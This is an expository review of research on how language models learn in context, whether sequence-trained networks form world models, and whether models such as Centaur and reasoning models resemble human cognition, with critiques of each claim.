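Dr Ingenia's method has to work on examples of human behaviour, but Hirahara's examples can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects to this change of examples, because a method might succeed on human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's examples. Human behaviour is full of structure; for instance, a record of people's chess moves will follow the rules of chess.

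He adds that the same proof would show that no one can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which networks have done since 2012. One could even use it to "prove" that no method can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The proof uses no facts about people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "picture labels" leaves every step intact. It actually shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, which computer scientists have accepted for decades, but many of those patterns can still be easy to learn.

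Van Rooij's team made the problem easier than real life in several ways, such as giving the method perfect data and a low pass mark. They might argue that the real problem must therefore be at least as hard. But they also made their version harder by requiring the method to handle any source of examples, and the paper doesn't show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst of those sources.

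A defender could also argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones that scramble information so thoroughly that nobody can learn them from examples. Guerzhoy doubts this argument because people have limited working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the data include what they write down, the learning problem may become much easier. If the data leave it out, the problem may be hopeless but no longer interesting, since no one would expect a machine to predict messages encrypted with a secret key it never sees.

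van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even their low standard. That is hard to accept for language models, at least in the narrow business of predicting text. Writing the next word is a human behaviour, and a model that gives the correct token a probability of 5 per cent, out of a list of tens of thousands, is far above chance. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations grow without limit. But the paper suggests that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough, and with that reply available, no successful test could count against its conclusion.

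Guerzhoy's objection doesn't refute the whole paper. He doesn't claim that machines can learn human-like cognition, and he agrees that nobody has proved they inevitably will. The many experiments that found differences between models and people also don't depend on a theorem. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely, describe the distribution of human behaviour mathematically, and show that learning from that distribution is hard even for a network whose design suits it. Simon and colleagues also list a mathematical account of natural data among the open problems for learning mechanics.

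## Two questions put to several methods

Researchers have used several kinds of evidence to study how language models learn from examples in their input, and the results largely fit together. They have also studied whether networks trained on sequences build an internal model of the world behind those sequences, but those results seem to contradict one another.

### Learning without changing the weights

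Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a language model can continue with "Cairo". The prompt doesn't mention capitals, and the model's weights don't change while it works out the task. This ability, called in-context learning, attracted wide attention with GPT-3 in 2020. Earlier networks could also learn from a few examples, but engineers had trained them to do it, for instance by reshuffling the labels for every new task so that memorising them was useless. Language models develop the ability from training on internet text, which isn't arranged in this way.

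Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause of in-context learning in the statistics of ordinary text. Words come in bursts, so a rare name that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear there again. Text also has a few very common words and a huge number of rare ones. The team built these properties into artificial data and trained small networks on it.

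Their data were handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then a ninth for the network to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by memorising the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the network could also find it earlier in the sequence and copy its label. A second character also appeared three times, so that the network could not find the answer just by choosing the most common label. The researchers then tested for in-context learning with two characters that the network had never seen, labelled 0 and 1 at random.

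The networks learned in context only when the data were bursty and contained many rare characters. With few characters, they memorised the labels instead. In most of the experiments, whatever strengthened one ability weakened the other. Large language models have both, and the team found a way to get both in one network by making some characters much more common than others. If x is a character's rank in order of frequency, its probability was

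p(x) ∝ 1/x^α.

At α = 0, all characters were equally common, and the networks learned only from context. When α was high, they memorised the common characters and stopped learning from context. At α = 1, where the second most common character appears half as often as the most common, they did both well. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this formula with α close to 1. Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence, because the best value of α may depend on how the network is trained.

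Andrew Lampinen, who worked on the study, interprets it as a rational analysis in *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*. There are too many rare items to memorise, and burstiness makes the recent past a good place to look for the answer. But the data don't explain everything, because recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, never did better than chance on the same data.

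### Working out which task it is

In the test with unfamiliar characters, the right label was always in the input. But "Cairo" isn't in the list of countries and capitals, so a model can't produce it by copying. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers an account that covers such cases. Its example is a prompt that gives Albert Einstein's nationality as German and Mahatma Gandhi's as Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3's most probable next word was "Polish".

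Xie and colleagues start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject and format, which they call its concept. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. It can do the same with a prompt:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts. Suppose a model initially finds a list of occupations 20 times as likely as a list of nationalities, and each example fits nationalities 10 times better. After two examples, nationalities lead by 5 to 1, and after three by 50 to 1. On this account, the examples don't teach the model anything about Marie Curie. They tell it which of the things it already knows to use.

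Prompts, however, jump between subjects in ways that ordinary documents rarely do. A biography that gives Einstein's nationality rarely moves straight on to Gandhi's, and such jumps can mislead the model about the concept. Xie's team proved, for a simplified kind of text, that the model still settles on the right concept if each example provides more evidence than the jump takes away. For instance, if a jump cut the odds of the right concept by a factor of 3 and an example raised them by a factor of 10, the odds would still more than triple. Longer examples should therefore help, because they provide more evidence per jump.

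The team tested this on an artificial language with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, as predicted. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, which left the model no concept to infer. It also failed when the prompts used concepts absent from the training text.

Chan's networks, by contrast, succeeded on characters they had never seen, but the task was still the familiar one of finding the matching picture and copying its label. Xie's new concepts changed the rules for what follows what. The studies also disagree about recurrent networks, which beat transformers in Xie's experiments. Xie and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks happen to suit their artificial language, which is generated by a simple step-by-step process. Chan's task required looking up one specific earlier item, which attention does well.

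### Two heads that copy

Xie and Chan explain why a network should learn from context, but neither study shows which parts of the network do it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looked for those parts. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

Barez and colleagues use the sequence A B C A B as an example. To predict what comes after the second B, the network needs two heads in different layers. The first head records in each token's vector which token came before it.

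| Position | Token | Note added by the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | follows A |
| 3 | C | follows B |
| 4 | A | follows C |
| 5 | B | follows A |

The second head is the induction head. At position 5 the current token is B, so the head searches for the note "follows B". It finds one at position 3, where the token is C, and raises the probability of C. Without the notes, a search for B would lead back to position 2, which holds B rather than the token after it. A transformer with only one layer cannot form the circuit, because an earlier layer has to write the notes.

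The procedure works whatever A, B and C are, so researchers identify induction heads by giving a network a random string of tokens followed by a copy of it. The network can't predict the copy from anything it has memorised about language. A looser version of the procedure that also matches similar tokens could solve Chan's task by finding a similar character and copying the label after it.

Olsson and colleagues argued that such heads might account for most in-context learning. They followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads appeared suddenly and early, and in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. When they changed the transformer's design so that the heads could form earlier, the improvement also came earlier. Switching the heads off in small networks greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had mainly correlations,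 and they described their case as preliminary. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites later work by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova, who found that removing the leading induction heads from language models made in-context learning significantly worse on a range of tasks.

### Training a model not to copy

Two abilities may appear at the same moment without one depending on the other. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the link by training two models, each with a billion weights, on the same text. For one model, they left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens. This removed about 32 per cent of the tokens from the loss and most of the reward for copying.

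The model trained without the reward for copying became much worse at repeating random strings. Early in training, its accuracy was 13.3 per cent, compared with 93.7 for the ordinary model. Learning from fewer tokens could not alone explain the difference, because a control model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random reached 93.5 per cent. The altered model also had only one head that strongly matched earlier tokens, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and that head developed gradually.

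It could still learn tasks from examples. On 34 tasks such as naming capitals, it averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary model 20.6. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, it did better than the ordinary model, by 22.1 per cent to 15.1. Some of the ordinary model's earlier success had evidently come from copying an answer that happened to be in the prompt.

These scores are low, and the main comparison uses one model of each kind, although two further runs and a larger pair of models gave similar results. Şahin and colleagues also reduced copying without eliminating it. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model doesn't need the sudden formation of induction heads to learn such tasks. It doesn't contradict the studies that removed the heads from trained models, because a model that developed induction heads may rely on them even if a model with few of them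 can learn the same tasks another way.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure in-context learning. Olsson's team compared a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. If the later token is easier to predict, the model has used the text in between. This measure includes everything a model can get from context, but ordinary text is so repetitive that most of the measured improvement comes from copying. When Şahin and colleagues applied the measure only to tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared. So induction heads could be responsible for most in-context learning by Olsson's measure, but for much less of the ability to pick up a task from examples.

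### When networks memorise

Chan's team noticed that some networks learned from context early in training and later switched to memorising. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why. In the simplest of its three tasks, a network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next one. Every training sequence comes from one of a fixed number of urns, each with its own mixture of colours.

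A network could memorise the training urns, work out which one it is seeing, and predict from that urn's mixture. Or it could ignore the particular urns and count colours. Suppose there are two training urns, one with 90 per cent red balls and one with 20 per cent, and the rest are blue. The network has seen three red balls and one blue. A memoriser finds the first urn about 11 times as likely as the second and gives red a probability of 0.84. A generaliser that begins by treating every mixture as equally likely uses the formula

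(red balls seen + 1) / (balls seen + 2) = 4/6 ≈ 0.67.

Both calculations follow Bayes' rule but start from different priors. The memoriser does better on the training urns, but the generaliser also works on urns that were not in the training set.

Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two. Over the course of training, the weights shift according to

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK,

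where N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memoriser's loss is on the training data, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. Early on, the penalty for complexity is decisive and the network generalises. As N grows, the advantage in loss catches up and the network may switch to memorising. More urns make the memoriser more complex, because it has more mixtures to store, so the switch comes later. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔK would quadruple the training needed before the switch.

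The team estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs, then fitted three constants to the networks' behaviour. The formula predicted the outputs of trained networks very closely, including in conditions not used in the fitting. For a second task, in which networks had to infer a numerical rule from examples, it explained an average of 97 per cent of the variation. It also predicted how the time of the switch would grow with the number of urns, although the latest switches came later than predicted.

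The analysis helps reconcile the earlier results. Xie's transformers had only five concepts to learn, which favours memorising, and Wurgaft and colleagues classify Xie's account as describing a memoriser. Chan's networks had up to 12,800 kinds of character, so labelling from context suited them better.

Some researchers have called generalising "non-Bayesian" because it isn't the best strategy for the training tasks. Wurgaft's team replies that it can be the best strategy for a learner that is also biased toward simple solutions. A critic could object that almost any behaviour is optimal under some assumptions. The reply is that the formula worked in new conditions with only three adjustable constants. But it has been shown to work only for small networks and tasks with two obvious strategies.

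### One ability at several levels

Most of these accounts answer different questions, so they can all be right.

| Account | Marr's level | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Computational | Which training data make it worthwhile to learn from context |
| Xie and colleagues | Computational | What an ideal predictor would infer from a prompt |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Computational, with a cost for complexity | When a network generalises and when it memorises |
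| Olsson and colleagues | Algorithmic and implementation | How a transformer finds an earlier pattern and copies what followed |

Ku and colleagues place induction heads at the implementation level. But the rule these heads implement, "find the last occurrence and copy what came next", is also an algorithm, and other kinds of machine could follow it.

Two studies from 2026 connect the levels directly. One, *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proves that a two-layer induction circuit can combine evidence from longer and shorter stretches of matching text, as well as copy and count. When every sequence began with a special start marker, trained networks used the marker to add a small constant to each count, just as the formula for the urn adds 1. On some of the tasks, their predictions matched those of an ideal Bayesian predictor. A network can therefore both use induction heads and approximate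 Bayesian inference, so evidence for one description doesn't count against the other.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found four circuits in small transformers, each of which learned from context in a different way. Where the networks generalised, they used a kind of induction head that gathers statistics about which item follows which. But a circuit that recognises a task could also generalise under stricter conditions, so a network's success on new tasks isn't enough to identify its circuit.

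The accounts do compete at the algorithmic level. One proposal is that a transformer's layers apply something like gradient descent, the series of small adjustments used in training, to the examples in the prompt. Another is that the model recognises the task and retrieves a stored representation of it, which fits "Cairo" and "Polish" better than copying does. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* notes that nobody has yet found a complete circuit for this second proposal in a language model. Şahin and colleagues found, however, that heads that seem to carry task information still mattered in the model they had trained not to copy. On simple problems, gradient descent and Bayesian inference can give nearly the same answers. To tell them apart, researchers would need to find problems on which the two make different mistakes, then intervene on the quantity each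 is supposed to compute.

### A board that nobody showed the network

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs are turned over. Every move must turn over at least one disc, so a person has to know which colour is on each square to know which moves are legal.

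Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a transformer on lists of moves from millions of randomly generated Othello games, without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error. It still did so when the team removed from its training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, even though it could not have memorised how those games continued.

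The researchers then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes did badly, but probes made of small neural networks were wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent when applied to a network with random weights. The team also changed the activity so that the probe would read a different colour on one square. The network's predictions changed to match the new board, even for boards that no legal game could produce. Such boards are a good control, because the network cannot have memorised what follows them.

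Neel Nanda and two colleagues showed in 2023 that the earlier linear probes had failed because the researchers had labelled the discs black and white. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained on the labels "mine" and "theirs" recovered the state of the board almost perfectly.

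In 2024 a group including Adam Karvonen examined how the network works out the state of the board. It seemed to use many narrow rules that each applied to particular squares and recent moves, and the group found no sign of a single general procedure for turning discs over. A person who had learned the game this way would know where the discs were without being able to state the rule for turning them over.

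### An impossible map of Manhattan

Keyon Vafa and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on directions for New York taxi journeys, such as "north, east, east". The transformers nearly always proposed a turn that the streets allowed, and a probe could usually identify the taxi's current intersection from their activity.

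The team then tested whether the networks' predictions were consistent with any map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions should be possible after both. If they lead to different intersections, some directions should be possible after only one of them. The networks often failed both tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map that a network's directions implied, it contained streets that do not exist, some of which passed over others. These errors mattered when the team forced detours at about 1 per cent of turns. A network trained on the shortest routes then completed only about two-thirds of its journeys correctly, while networks trained on random wandering coped much better.

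A second study by Vafa and others, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), concerned planets. A transformer learned to predict positions in simulated solar systems very accurately. The researchers then trained it briefly to output the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G × m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The forces it gave were wrong. The formula that best described them looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

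Accurate prediction doesn't require the right law. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with gravity, and anyone who knows a planet's ellipse and its timing can predict where it will be next month. The network may have learned something closer to Kepler's description, or a set of rules that work only for the orbits in its training data.

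### What counts as a world model

The studies appear to disagree about whether networks like these learn world models, but each of them tests something different.

| What "world model" could mean | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network holds the current state of the world and uses it | Read the state with a probe, then change it | The Othello network passed |
| All histories that lead to the same state have the same continuations | Compare what the network allows after different histories | Taxi networks often failed |
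| What the network learned about the world carries over to new tasks | Train it briefly on a new question about the same world | The orbit network failed |

Vafa and his colleagues applied their own tests to Othello, and the results reduce the conflict. A network trained on random games was almost perfectly consistent, but one trained on championship games was not, although its moves were nearly always legal. Strong players reach only a small range of positions, much as taxis keep to efficient routes. In both cases, the networks seem to have learned less about the parts of the world that rarely appeared in their training data.

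In the 2025 study, even Othello networks did poorly on the test of new tasks. They tended to treat two boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves, even if their discs were arranged differently. This simplification is reasonable for a network trained only to predict the next move. It is also consistent with the earlier interventions, which measured success by the legal moves the network predicted.

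Nobody disputes the measurements, so much of this disagreement is about what "world model" means. Some networks have one if the term covers any internal state that tracks the world and affects the output. If a world model must also be consistent everywhere and contain the true laws, none of the networks described here has met that standard, and most people would not meet it either. In a 1978 study, Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to place Reno east of San Diego because Nevada is mostly east of California, although Reno is actually west of San Diego. Psychologists took this as evidence about how mental maps work, not as evidence that people have none. But someone who relies on a taxi network for directions has good reason to use the stricter standard, because a map with imaginary streets will fail when a road is closed.

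It is still unknown whether the taxi networks used the location that the probe found. Researchers could settle this with the Othello method, by changing the encoded location to a different intersection and checking whether the directions become valid from there. If they did so for many different routes, the network would have a usable representation of location, and its mistakes would come from what it had learned about the streets. If the directions still followed from the old route, the probe would have found information that the network largely does not use.

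For the planets, a better test would use a situation where Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law give different predictions, such as a heavy object passing through a solar system and pulling the planets off their ellipses. Researchers could train a network on some of these encounters and test it on others with different masses and distances. A network that had learned how force depends on mass and distance should predict the new encounters accurately, unlike one that had learned only the shapes of familiar paths.

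## Predicting people and explaining them

A network can predict where a planet will be next month without having learned the law of gravity. Similarly, a model may predict what people will do without working the way people do. Some researchers treat accurate prediction as evidence that it does work that way, at least roughly, and others think it is no evidence of that.

Machine-learning researchers have good reason to value prediction. They rely on held-out scores because a model that predicts the choices of people whose data was not used to train it can't have memorised those choices. Most theories in psychology cover only one kind of task, but a model that predicts people's behaviour in many tasks must have captured some real regularities in it.

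Critics reply that very different mechanisms can capture the same regularities. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses repeatedly between two options. Option A pays off 80 per cent of the time for the first 50 rounds and 20 per cent of the time after that, while option B does the reverse. Suppose a person chooses A for 55 rounds, notices the change, and chooses B for the remaining 45. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is right 98 times out of 99. But if the rule has to play the game itself and starts with A, it will choose A in every round. It predicts the person almost perfectly but cannot adapt when the payoffs change, which is the ability the game tests.

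### A model trained on ten million choices

Much of the dispute concerns Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Two of them, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, had earlier given GPT-3 the card puzzle. The team started with Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, and assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each person's session as text, with the instructions and, for each trial, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next.

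The team then trained the model to predict only the human choices in the text. They kept Llama's original weights fixed and added new ones, equal in number to 0.15 per cent of the originals. Training took about five days on one processor.

The team trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They measured its average loss on those people's choices, which is lower when the model gives the choices a higher probability. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with established cognitive models, each built for a particular kind of task, such as a model of how people weigh gambles.

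| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar learning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

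The other three rows test whether Centaur generalises beyond its training experiments. One uses a new version of a Psych-101 learning task, with magic carpets instead of spaceships that search planets for treasure. Another uses a gambling task with three options, whereas Psych-101 included only gambling tasks with two options or more than three. The third uses logical reasoning problems from a law school entrance test. The team had deliberately left all studies of logical reasoning out of Psych-101. They had no cognitive model that could sensibly be applied to these problems, but Centaur also beat Llama on them.

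People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain, and the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions tracked people's response times better than Llama's did. The team also used the models' internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the learning task. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's, although Centaur's training included no brain data.

The comparison with Centaur is somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. Namazova and colleagues point out that psychologists usually fit a model to each participant and then predict that person's later choices, whereas Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameter values to all participants. Centaur could still adjust to individuals, because it read all of a person's earlier choices before predicting the next one.

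### Digits, false instructions and a hidden switch

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues consider Psych-101 a valuable resource but object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nobody had tested Centaur severely. They gave it a short-term memory test in which people hear or read a list of digits and repeat it. Most people manage about seven digits. Centaur repeated 256 perfectly, as Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Bowers said his team could also prompt Centaur to respond in 1 millisecond, which no person could do.

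The memory result is more informative than the reaction time result. A transformer can copy every digit from its input, whereas a person has to hold the digits in mind. A long list can distinguish these two mechanisms, which give the same answers on a short one. Binz and colleagues had claimed that Centaur could simulate people "in any experiment expressible in natural language", which includes recalling a list of digits. The memory result refutes that claim, but not the narrower one that Centaur predicts people well in experiments like those it trained on. The reaction time result probably shows less, because Centaur produces text and has no response time comparable to a person's.

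In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on information about the task a person is doing. They made three altered versions of the text for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. The first version left out the instructions. The second replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, whatever else the text contained. The third kept only the list of choices.

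Centaur still predicted people better than the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two tasks when it was given only the list of choices. Its predictions were worse in every altered version than with the original text, so it did use the information that was removed or changed. Liu and Ding nevertheless conclude that it doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

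The false instruction is weak evidence for this. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the record soon shows the participant pressing other keys. Anyone who read that record would conclude that the participant was ignoring the instruction, and would disregard it when predicting the next choice. The bare list of choices is a better test. A list such as J, J, I, J doesn't show what the participant saw or won, yet on two tasks, predictions from such lists alone beat those of models that had all of this information. A good score on those tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model has captured how people do them.

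But shortcuts may not be the whole explanation. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tested similar models on 32 experiments, removing the instructions, the stimuli, the feedback or the earlier choices. The information the models used depended on the task, which would be surprising if they relied only on shortcuts.

Namazova and colleagues had Centaur make choices itself instead of only predicting them. In the game with the hidden switch, it predicted choices better than Llama, but it adapted less well than Llama when it made the choices itself. In some runs it never changed to the better option. The choices it predicted in this game came from a simple learning formula rather than from people, so the comparison with human behaviour is indirect.

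The second test by Namazova's team used human data and a task from Centaur's training, the one in which GPT-3 had shown no deliberate exploration. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur didn't reproduce this difference in the team's simulations, whereas Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored about as much as people and earned about as many points. Binz and colleagues estimated how strongly the lesser-known option attracted each player, while Namazova's team counted how often each player chose the better option. Someone would have to apply both measures to the same simulated games to find out whether the results conflict.

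In the third test, which was new to Centaur, players must use feedback to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes. Centaur kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones far more often than people did, and a specialised model predicted people's behaviour better than Centaur did.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models without Centaur's training could match its results. Other language models were given background information about the learning task with the spaceships, and some of them predicted people about as well as Centaur did. Models without Centaur's training also matched the brain scans closely. Da Pelo and colleagues call it an "ascription fallacy" to credit a machine with the human mechanism because it produces human results. Different mechanisms can produce the same result,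 as they do in the flight of birds and aeroplanes.

These findings weaken the claim that training on human choices gave Centaur something special, at least for this task. They don't show that Centaur works differently from people, because nobody knows how the other models do the task either. Da Pelo and colleagues also want to judge models by how closely their internal structure matches the mind's. They accept that no model can match in every respect, citing Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's remark that the best model of a cat is another cat. A critic therefore has to specify which differences matter for a given question. The ability to recall 256 digits, for example, clearly matters for a theory of short-term memory.

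### Using a black box to improve a theory

Orr and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Even Wrong* that a 2024 version of the Centaur paper described the model as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that this claim was toned down for publication. The published paper leaves it to future research to turn the model into a unified theory. Orr and colleagues think Centaur leads away from such a theory, towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition".

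When The New York Times (2025) reported on Centaur, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest called prediction "a red herring", because the team had used no theory of cognition to build the model. Gary Lupyan, another cognitive scientist, said the goal was understanding. Binz agreed that Centaur didn't yet point to a new theory, "at least not out of the box". He hoped it could serve as a benchmark for other people's theories.

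Binz and colleagues had already tried this on a study in which people chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product as good or bad. The team first prompted DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain people's choices. Its proposed explanation was that people count the good ratings and, if the products are tied, follow the most reliable expert. The team wrote this rule as a formula, which fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study.

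The new rule still fitted people's choices much less well than Centaur did. It scored 181.7 on AIC, a measure that rewards accurate prediction and penalises extra adjustable values, while Centaur scored 72.5 (lower is better). The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.

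This suggested that people blend the two strategies instead of switching from one to the other. Suppose the most reliable expert likes only product A, while the second and third like only product B. Counting favours B by two to one. Under the strategy that favours the best expert, the team gave the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A wins by 1 to 0.75. If a person's choice depends 90 per cent on these weights and 10 per cent on counting, the totals are

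A: 1

B: (0.9 × 0.75) + (0.1 × 2) = 0.875,

and A wins. A person who relies more on counting would choose B. The blended model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and anyone can read what it says about people.

This procedure only requires Centaur to predict some choices that the current theory treats as noise. Centaur doesn't need to work like a person to do that, so the digit test and the missing theory are no objection to using it this way. Shortcuts could still be a problem, because we may learn nothing about how people weigh experts from a choice that Centaur predicts using earlier key presses. The researchers also designed the blended model after studying the choices it then had to fit, and fewer than 100 people took part. Testing the blended model on a new group of participants would be a stricter test.

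### How long people think, and how much models write

Reasoning models write more before answering some questions than others, so the length of their reasoning can also be compared with how long people take to answer. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same problems, timed the people in milliseconds, and counted the tokens in the models' reasoning.

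The team gave people and models seven kinds of problem. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that arithmetic took both the least effort and the coloured grids of ARC the most. For DeepSeek-R1, de Varda (2025) gives a correlation of 0.97 between people's average times and the model's average token counts across the seven kinds. Within a single kind, the correlation averaged 0.57.

The correlation of 0.57 is more informative than the correlation of 0.97, which rests on only seven averages. Almost any measure of effort would rank a page of coloured grids above a sum. The lower correlation means the number of tokens accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times among problems of the same kind. De Varda and his senior colleague Evelina Fedorenko see this as one way the models think like people. They don't claim that the models recreate human intelligence, and they note that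 the written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right.

Vankov, Bowers and their colleagues objected that a correlation doesn't show a shared process. Developers may train models on examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions, and the models may simply reproduce that pattern. To test this, they varied how much an open model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote on six of the seven tasks, and its accuracy hardly changed on five. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people take longer to add two-digit numbers.

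If the extra tokens don't help a model to answer, calling them a cost of thinking is misleading. But short reasoning may be enough only for easy problems, so the result could depend on how hard the tasks were. The addition result doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from comparing people and the model directly on a change that makes the problem harder for people.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared right and wrong answers to the same problem and found another difference. People spent less time on attempts they got wrong, perhaps because they had given up or guessed, while reasoning models wrote more on theirs. Both groups took longer over harder problems, so the usual correlation across problems doesn't show this difference.

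Other studies have found the same correlation in new tasks. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, found it in three leading models making decisions about online content. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, studied abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence, as when someone sees wet grass and concludes that it rained. Arthur chose this task to try to rule out the explanation that Vankov and colleagues had proposed. A syllogism can look hard because of its form, and a model could learn to write more whenever it meets that form. Arthur argues that abductive problems have no such outward signs of difficulty.

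In a September 2026 study, Arthur compared how long people took to answer problems with the token counts of seven reasoning models. There were 160 problems, and 120 people answered 40 each. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance.

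Longer problems take longer to read, and this alone can create a correlation between people's times and a model's token counts. If each has a correlation of 0.7 with the length of the problem, they will have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other, even with no other connection between them. Arthur therefore removed the effect of length. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 and were statistically significant for every reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, had a correlation of 0.20, not significantly lower than the 0.33 of DeepSeek-R1. The study therefore doesn't establish that reasoning training produces the similarity.

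People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. People got 82.5 per cent right when DeepSeek-R1 was right, and 47.8 per cent when it was wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models were reasoning, since a model that had memorised the answers should have got nearly all of them right. But each problem had only two possible answers, so people were almost evenly divided on the ones R1 missed, and some of those may have been ambiguous. Shared errors are better evidence of a shared mechanism when people and models give the same wrong answer and a clear argument shows that it is wrong.

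### The stew on the table

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) collected errors of this kind and then looked for their cause inside the models. Zach Studdiford and Lupyan, the researcher who had said that the goal was understanding, wrote short stories about everyday events. In one, the coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader is asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove, and 79 per cent of people said so. When the story was about stew instead, fewer than 1 per cent said it gets colder.

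A reader who reasoned from a general understanding of stoves and tables should treat coffee and stew alike. Studdiford and Lupyan think people instead match the whole scene to patterns they know, and that stew and a hot stove fit a familiar pattern. People also judged directions more accurately when Ali was north or south of a city than when Ali was north or south of a painting, although the geometry is the same.

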